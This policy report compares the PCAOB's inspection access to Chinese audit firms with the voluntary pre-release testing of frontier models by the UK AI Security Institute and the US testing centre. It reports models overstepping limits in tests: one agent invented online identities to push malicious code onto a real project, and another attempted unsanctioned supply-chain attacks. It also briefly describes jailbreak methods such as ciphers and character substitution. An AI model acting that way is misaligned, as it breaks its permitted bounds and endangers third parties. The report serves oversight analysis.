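On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) found that Chinese authorities were preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 of these firms had signed audit reports for 191 public companies, worth about $1.9 trillion in total. The SEC later identified more than 170 China-based companies, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. Bans were due to begin in 2024, and the Senate had already passed a bill to bring them forward to 2023.

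Chinese cooperation began before a formal agreement. The PCAOB opened three investigations of accounting firms in March 2022, and the CSRC started helping it obtain documents in April, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). On 26 August the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The SEC did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request, and the two sides described the agreement differently. The table compares their descriptions with what American officials said had happened by December.

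| Subject | American description | Chinese description | American officials' account of the first inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The PCAOB alone chooses the audits | The two sides plan inspections through "thorough communications" | The PCAOB chose without Chinese input |
| Work papers | Inspectors see complete papers, but can only view certain items, such as personal data | Chinese regulators obtain and transfer the papers, and both sides agree how to protect sensitive data | Inspectors saw everything they requested and received copies on time |
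| Interviews | Inspectors have direct access to all the auditors involved | Chinese regulators take part | Chinese authorities arranged every interview requested |
| Sharing with the SEC | The PCAOB can pass on information freely | Chinese data and privacy laws govern transfers | The PCAOB can pass information to the SEC |

The Congressional Research Service warned that China could use its role in inspections to delay them or restrict information. Chinese officials required the PCAOB to work from Hong Kong. An auditor may speak less freely with a Chinese official in the room, even if the inspector asks the questions directly.

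More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. Neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities learned of the choice until after the agreement was in place. The inspectors started with five audits, then added two, one at each firm, in which the firm had assisted another auditor. They added an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. The late additions were a useful test because nobody had much time to prepare the files.

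The PCAOB also deliberately chose kinds of audits that China had refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. On 15 December it withdrew its 2021 finding. Gensler was more guarded, saying in remarks carried by the legal publisher CCH that China had complied "at least in 2022".

### What the inspectors found

In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it had examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. In each of these seven audits, inspectors thought the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the company's accounts or financial controls. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected worldwide in 2022, about 40 per cent of the audits it examined had such deficiencies.

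A deficient audit means that the auditor had too little evidence to vouch for the company's accounts, which may still be correct. The PCAOB deliberately picks risky audits, so the results cannot be used to estimate the quality of Chinese audits in general. Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair, said such rates were "not unexpected" in places it was inspecting for the first time, according to CNN (2023). KPMG Huazhen accepted the findings and said it had taken steps to address them. The two firms mattered to many investors because they audited 40 per cent of the relevant market, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems*.

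The high rates are also some evidence that the inspectors had real access. If Chinese authorities had let them see only the best files, they would probably have found fewer problems. But work papers show what an auditor did, so they may not reveal a fraud that the company hid from its auditor.

The PCAOB publishes the weaknesses its inspectors find in a firm's quality controls if the firm does not correct them within 12 months. In November 2023 it also fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million over staff who had shared answers to internal training tests.

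### Whether the threat of a ban caused the change

The PCAOB credited the Act with giving it the leverage to win access, and the Congressional Research Service judged that the Act had "likely prompted" the agreement. The PCAOB and Congress both had an interest in that explanation, but the Chinese side's behaviour also supports it. The CSRC said it hoped the agreement would allow the companies to avoid delisting. The two sides signed less than three weeks before the deadline Gensler gave for getting inspectors on the ground in time to finish that year.

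Williams became chair of the PCAOB in January 2022, but the board's right to inspect foreign firms was two decades old. The main change was a heavier penalty, which raised R, the cost of refusal in the model from the first section. About 200 Chinese companies worth $1.3 trillion traded on American exchanges in 2022. A ban would not have destroyed all that value, since companies such as Alibaba and JD.com already had shares trading in Hong Kong. But the American stock market was 2.6 times the size of the mainland and Hong Kong markets combined, so losing access to it would have been expensive.

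After lockdowns in Shanghai and other cities, China's economy grew by only 0.4 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2022, and Beijing had good reason to reassure foreign investors. The weak economy probably made the threatened ban more painful, but alone it gave China little reason to admit inspectors, because before the Act Chinese companies could raise American money without admitting them. The scandals of the early 2010s had also damaged investors' confidence in Chinese companies, and China did not open the firms then. Since the slump and the threat coincided in 2022, this case alone cannot show whether China would have resisted the same threat in a stronger year.

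China also had less to lose by allowing inspections. Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) notes that five state-owned companies moved to leave the New York exchanges shortly before the agreement. Their departure would leave fewer sensitive papers open to future inspections. The view-only procedure and the Hong Kong location also addressed some Chinese objections. The threatened ban probably led China to agree, and these arrangements made the agreement easier to accept.

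The case is therefore strong evidence that a legal right of access can remain useless until refusal carries a heavy penalty. It is weaker evidence that a smaller threat would work, and few inspectors can threaten to shut companies worth $1.3 trillion out of a market. The threat also exposed American investors to losses, since they owned many of the shares.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Botic said the PCAOB was in its fourth year of inspecting firms in China and Hong Kong and had reported critical findings at every firm it inspected. In December 2025, the PCAOB had no finding of denied access in effect, according to its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*.

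Some American politicians doubt that the access is complete. In July 2025 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott wrote to the SEC that the agreement let the Chinese government control access and withhold some kinds of information (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025). They cited no case in which inspectors had failed to get a document. But outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because most of the public evidence that China has complied comes from the PCAOB.

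Paul Atkins, Gensler's successor, told senators in February 2026 that a newly appointed board would examine whether access was robust. Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, described this as a response to suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. The SEC had just approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the board, 9.4 per cent less than the previous year's, according to Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*.

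In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). In 2022 the inspectors had worked from Hong Kong. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that Logothetis's visit was the first to the mainland by a PCAOB head since the agreement took effect, and that the American side insisted it had not lowered its standards.

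The threat that led China to open the firms to inspection may weaken as Chinese companies change auditors. About 70 mainland companies listed in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, and Botic said most of them used auditors outside China. The PCAOB can inspect an American or Singaporean firm without Beijing's permission, although much of the evidence for its audit may still be in China. A new finding against firms headquartered in China would not cover companies with auditors elsewhere, so China would lose less by refusing access again.

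## The UK AI Security Institute and voluntary access to unreleased models

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, often before release. It has no legal right to inspect an unreleased model and no penalty to impose if a developer refuses, so it relies on developers to hand their models over. The American audit regulator did have a legal right to inspect Chinese accounting firms, though for years it lacked a penalty heavy enough to enforce it. Most of the AI developers are American, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, to withhold new models from the institute. The British government had to lobby to get the institute's access restored.

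### Pledges at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute in November 2023, when he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce that his government had set up that year with £100 million. The institute is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

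At the summit, companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with a group of governments that states should help to test new models before and after release. The agreement was a statement of intent, with no minimum testing time and no penalty for a company that withdrew. The UK government said that the institute would not be a regulator, so it could not order a company to hand over a model or delay a launch.

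The pledges produced little at first. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing the institute to explain what its tests involved and how long they would take. In April Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta, among others, had not yet shared their next models before release, although Google DeepMind had allowed some early access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Politico relied partly on unnamed sources, but Clegg's comment suggests that Meta, at least, did not feel bound to give the British institute early access.

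Access improved later in 2024. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it was released in June, and by December the British and American institutes had published joint tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He did not name Meta. Two months later, Anthropic launched a model without giving it to the institute.

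### What a company gets in return

A developer that gives the institute access to an unreleased model uses staff time shortly before a launch, runs some risk of a leak and may have to respond to an unwelcome report. It loses little by refusing if other developers refuse too, as several did in early 2024. The institute therefore has to make granting access useful to the developer.

The AI Security Institute's staff include experts in adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that make a model misbehave, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. These testers report the weaknesses they find to the developer, which in effect gets a free security review from people who have also attacked its competitors' models.

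The institute can also draw on knowledge that companies lack. It consults the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and it can ask government scientists who have read classified work on weapons. A developer can easily test whether its model answers questions about nerve agents, but it has few lawful ways to learn which answers would help somebody make one.

Government testing also has some value as an endorsement, because a company can tell customers and ministers that a state body examined its model before launch. The endorsement is informal, since the institute does not certify models as safe. It shows that the company submitted to a test, but people can easily take it to mean that the model passed.

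An inspector that has to stay useful to a company may hesitate to criticise it, as some New York Fed staff did with Goldman Sachs. The institute has still published results that are unflattering to developers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI's new model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two of its predecessors. In a supply-chain attack, someone inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. OpenAI still gave the institute its next flagship model six weeks later, so criticism did not end access in this case.

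Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some of them recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But that same year OpenAI agreed to raise $40 billion in a single funding round, more than 400 times the institute's annual budget. The institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service, while Anthropic offered research engineers more than $300,000. Some researchers will accept lower pay for public service or for the chance to see several companies' models, but the institute cannot count on keeping them.

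### What access has meant in practice

In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the institute and with the US government's AI testing centre. Whittaker summarises their accounts in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

OpenAI gave the institute access to the safeguards of GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. This included "helpful-only" variants, which answer requests that the public version would refuse. Testers could also read the reasoning of the safety monitor, the system that checks for dangerous biological requests, so they could see why it had missed an attack and design a better one. Without this access, they would have known only that the attack got through. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters.

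Anthropic let the British and American testers attack successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its Claude models. The testers hid harmful requests in ciphers and found universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards across many different questions. They also automated the search for better attacks. Anthropic then changed the filters' architecture.

The institute credited the results to in-depth access that included non-public tools and details of the safeguards. All these accounts come from participants who wanted the partnership to look successful, and a company has little reason to publicise a weakness it has not fixed. Still, the specific fixes are good evidence that the testers found things the companies had missed. The testers could do this because they saw several versions of the safeguards over time. A tester who gets one version for a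 few days can report a weakness but may never learn whether the fix works.

Reduced safeguards also make testing more dangerous. Over four days in July 2026, the institute ran 122 cyber tests with internet access and without the developers' filters. eWEEK reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

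A developer could reasonably cite such an incident as a reason to give outsiders less access, although OpenAI and Meta had similar accidents in tests that summer. When the institute tested GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour, it used other language models to simulate the whole scenario, so the model's actions reached no real people. It ran the test before the public release, again with the filters off, to find out what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it.

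### The test on a simulated company network

On 1 December 2026 the institute published the results of its hardest test so far of whether a model can break into a company's computers without human help. The test used Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that took five months to build. The security firm SpecterOps worked on it with the institute, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

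Each of the institute's earlier ranges had a built-in weakness for the model to find. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier range that imitates a small, poorly defended company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Zero Energy range had stronger defences and no deliberate weakness, so a model had to find a route the builders had not planned. The table shows how three OpenAI models did.

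| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The successful models tested their own guesses by experiment and wrote or fixed the tools they needed. No model had worked this way in the institute's earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, said he had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

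The institute's cyber team states in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security staff were watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. But the older model failed every attempt, so the simulated network was still hard enough to distinguish between the models' abilities.

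The institute began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November and finished on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. It is less clear whether the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before it went on sale in early September. The public learned the results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

A developer has little time to act on a bad result if testing ends four days before launch. SecureBio, another outside tester, had more time with the same model. It received access on 26 October, three weeks before release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found that an early variant, tested without the outer layer of biological filters, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

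The institute's result concerned the model's capabilities, which a developer cannot patch in the same way. It could still have affected which safeguards OpenAI added or who could use the model. By launch, OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute said its own results supported that rating. An outside test that agrees with the company is stronger evidence than the company's word alone. The British government also had its own use for the finding, since the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences, and this required access to the model but no power over OpenAI.

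The test also shows that an inspector of AI spends its money mainly on preparing tests. The range took five months of skilled work, while all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000, if most runs cost about as much as the median one. The next model will probably solve the range too, so the institute would learn little by testing it there.

### The American request of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to the institute. Jones reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards and is meant for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic offered it only to approved American organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

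According to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), British officials feared that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reports that others saw growing protectionism among American developers. A government has good reason to stay polite when it loses access that depends on a company's permission, and in public the Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to collaborate closely with its partners in industry, "including Anthropic".

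On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company commented.

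Most reports referred only to "new models". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to three that had gone on sale on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico treated the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was already complying. This is plausible because Anthropic mentioned its coordination with the American government at the launch. However, the company never said that a request from Washington was the reason for the decision. The table lists the models in order.

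| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did the institute test it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to American organisations only | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Yes, from 10 to 13 November |

American officials explained that they wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports. A senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

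The security argument has some force for a model like Mythos 5.1. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, whoever gets it first can repair their own systems or attack someone else's before others have access. The argument is weaker for models that were days away from public sale, because foreign customers would soon be able to use them. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of a consistent policy. American officials may have finished with that model early, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested.

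The requested delay can remove the whole benefit of early access. If American testing lasts until launch, British testers get the model when everyone else does, too late to influence its safeguards.

On 11 October, 17 days after the first report, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access without falling out with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced the next day that the institute would keep its access and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. The Telegraph said he had lobbied for the change, while Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles.

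Stan said he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone reliant on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution makes sense, because Britain's access still depended on permission and the White House could ask the companies to stop again. OpenAI delivered GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the reversal had a practical effect for at least one company. The Zero Energy results covered only OpenAI's models, though the institute expects to test other developers' models in future.

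The episode adds a third party to the first section's model of refusal. In September OpenAI and Anthropic also had to consider what they might lose by annoying their own government, which had used export controls against Anthropic's models in June. This made granting access riskier, and Britain had no comparable penalty for refusing it.

### Whether testing should become a legal duty

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. By August 2026 its government had not proposed compulsory testing. In July, before the American request, Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. In August he defended the voluntary system but would not rule out a law.

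Events since then have strengthened the argument for compulsory access. When Anthropic left the institute out, it got some bad press but faced no formal penalty. A law could penalize refusal, for instance by forbidding developers to sell untested models in Britain. It could also bind every large developer equally, so that companies that cooperate would not be at a disadvantage. Testers with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry that they might lose access to the next model if they wrote a harsh report.

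Opponents of compulsion can point to what the institute has gained from goodwill. In 2025 the companies supplied internal tools, explained their safeguards and kept sending new versions after each round of attacks. Parliament can require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it is harder to legally require engineers to be helpful. A company forced to cooperate might have its lawyers work out the least it has to provide.

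American bank supervision partly supports both sides. Examiners' legal powers have not destroyed their everyday cooperation with banks, but those powers also did not stop JPMorgan from withholding trading results. A right of access would probably guarantee the institute a model to test but be less reliable for getting a full explanation.

In September the White House was also able to override the companies' goodwill with a request. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, describes the institute's access as a form of patronage that depended on the good grace of American companies and, officials now suspected, of the US government. She still wants Britain to rely on its soft power, and she argues against a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the same month. The bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in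 Britain and make the government monitor and restrict possible precursors, which is a much broader aim than giving testers a right to see new models.

The more serious difficulty is the limited reach of a British law. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 there, so a duty tied to British sales would not have covered the model that started the dispute. Developers could also respond by launching later in Britain or not at all, and Britain accounts for only about 3 per cent of the world economy. China opened its audit firms to inspection because its companies stood to lose access to the American stock market, which was far harder to replace than the British market would be for AI developers.

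A legal duty could also subject companies to conflicting demands from two governments, as Chinese secrecy rules did to the accounting firms. If Britain required early access and the United States forbade it, a developer could obey both only by staying out of the British market until American officials had finished. British customers would have to wait for the model, and British testers would still not see it first.

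Any law would also have to define what the developer must submit. eWEEK notes that testing could cover either the underlying model alone or the complete agent, with its tools, logins and network access. The July incidents involved agents with internet access, so a law that covered only the model might miss the behaviour that worried people most. A detailed definition could become outdated within a year, while a vague one would let companies dispute what they have to submit.

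A British duty would work best against a developer that wants British customers and has no contrary instruction from the US government. Meta in 2024 fits that description better than Anthropic does in September 2026.

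## The US government's AI testing centre

The US government's AI testing centre is a small office in the Commerce Department. Unlike Britain's institute, which has to ask foreign companies for their models, it is in the developers' home country. By May 2026, five leading American companies had agreed to let it test their models before release. A month later, US officials told it to stop publishing the results.

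### Three names in three years

The office began as the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute's task was to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI, and it had no power to license a model or stop a release.

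In June 2025 President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre went on testing models, although its new name suggested a turn from safety towards faster development.

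By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which presumably explains the change.

### What the companies agreed to

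On 29 August 2024 the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's "major new models" before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

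The centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its two older agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware described the five companies with agreements as all the major American frontier developers. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions Meta, although Nick Clegg had said in 2024 that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

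NIST reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where testers can presumably use secret knowledge of weapons in questions they could not type into a company's ordinary service. But the company may then learn little about why its model worried the government.

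The companies can refuse any of this because no law makes them sign an agreement or submit a model. The word "frequently" implies that they sometimes leave the safeguards on. NIST announced no minimum testing time, no right to examine a model's weights and no penalty for a company that withdraws. It also did not explain who decides what the centre may publish about an unreleased model. That same month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft and did not explain why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

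Companies have several reasons to take part anyway. Testing can reveal weaknesses for them to fix. In an earlier test of Anthropic's safeguards, testers got past them by substituting characters or claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), which describes the test, adds that companies in the programme help define what the government regards as safe AI. Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. In early June 2026, OpenAI called for a stronger centre, which it would have had less reason to do if it expected the centre to obstruct its releases.

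A developer that refuses the centre access also has to consider the rest of the US government, which used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Refusing is therefore riskier than it appears from the agreements alone. Granting access may be riskier too, because officials elsewhere in the government could use a test result against the company.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

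By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. One that it published, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), covers a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone could download the model's weights, so the centre could run it on cloud processors without DeepSeek's permission.

The centre gave the model nine tests in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the tests in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the results, and it controlled the computing budgets and supporting software to keep the comparison fair. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to rule out a mistake in the setup.

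Two of the nine tests were not public, which made it hard for developers to train a model on the answers. One was a set of abstract puzzles. The centre built the other, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. The table gives the share of tasks solved on six of the nine tests.

| Test | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
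| PortBench (rewriting programs, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek's model scored close to the American models in science and mathematics, and beat Opus 4.6 on the mathematics test. But it scored far below them on the two private tests and the hacking challenges.

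To combine the scores, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model has an ability θ and a task has a difficulty δ, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The centre estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the record of successes and failures, then converted the abilities to a scale on which a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 times in 100.

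The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had made V4 look about as good as models released two months before it. The centre also found that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American model in ability and price, on five of the seven tests where it compared costs.

A company that reports its own scores can choose flattering tests, and here an outside tester corrected the impression the company's scores gave. But outsiders cannot repeat the centre's private tests, and the centre estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the tasks. The American government also has an interest in showing that American companies lead, though it published the finding on cost, which favours the Chinese model.

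The evaluation is good evidence that the centre can check a developer's claims. It is much weaker evidence on whether the centre could publish an unwelcome result about a company whose next model it hopes to receive. The centre's joint tests of American models with the British institute in 2024 came closer to addressing that question.

### The halt in publication

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the administration carried out a 2 June executive order that told other agencies to build classified tests of AI's cyber abilities. The centre could keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*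 summarises the Journal's story.

According to the Journal, the instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre could have held back only the sensitive parts, such as a detailed account of how a model broke into a network, which might help an attacker. A table of scores would help much less. The British institute has also continued to publish results on American models, so the centre's silence does not keep such findings secret.

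Rivalry between agencies may have contributed. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

The centre did publish at least one more report. On 23 July, it and the British institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, the British institute's earlier simulated network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 with their outer safeguards off. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

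Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within days, so the public needed the warning quickly. That may be why the administration allowed its publication. But the exception also fits a policy of publishing bad news about Chinese models but not about American ones, and one report is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Members of both parties objected to the halt. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

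Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He wanted answers to four questions by 1 September:

1. What justified the removal of two directors, the deletion of documents about the testing agreements and the block on the centre's reports?
2. How would the department respond to Kimi K3's security weaknesses and prevent similar incidents with later Chinese models?
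3. How would it measure and reduce the risks of open-weight Chinese models while the centre had no permanent director?
4. Would the centre test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

Only Khanna's first question dealt with how the government had treated the centre. The last was awkward for the administration, because its own AI Action Plan had told the centre to study censorship in Chinese models and publish the results as appropriate. Khanna cited a press report that the centre had stopped doing so. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre was still not publishing its research in November.

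### Money and directors

The centre receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer estimates the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It puts British funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

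According to Transformer, many people rank the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, or making models do what people intend. But the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. These documents may understate the centre's work, because they would probably leave out findings from classified tests. Still, a project like the Zero Energy range, which took five months to build, would occupy a much larger share of the American staff than of the British staff.

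Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the centre's director in April 2026. Burns had moved across the country and given up a stake in Anthropic to take the job. The White House removed Burns after four days. Officials were reportedly concerned about Burns's links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over autonomous weapons.

A director who has just left one of the inspected companies has a possible conflict of interest, though giving up the stake removed the financial part. The reported objection arose from the government's quarrel with the company rather than the usual worry about regulatory capture. If candidates are rejected because of such quarrels, the centre will find it harder to recruit people who know how the leading developers work.

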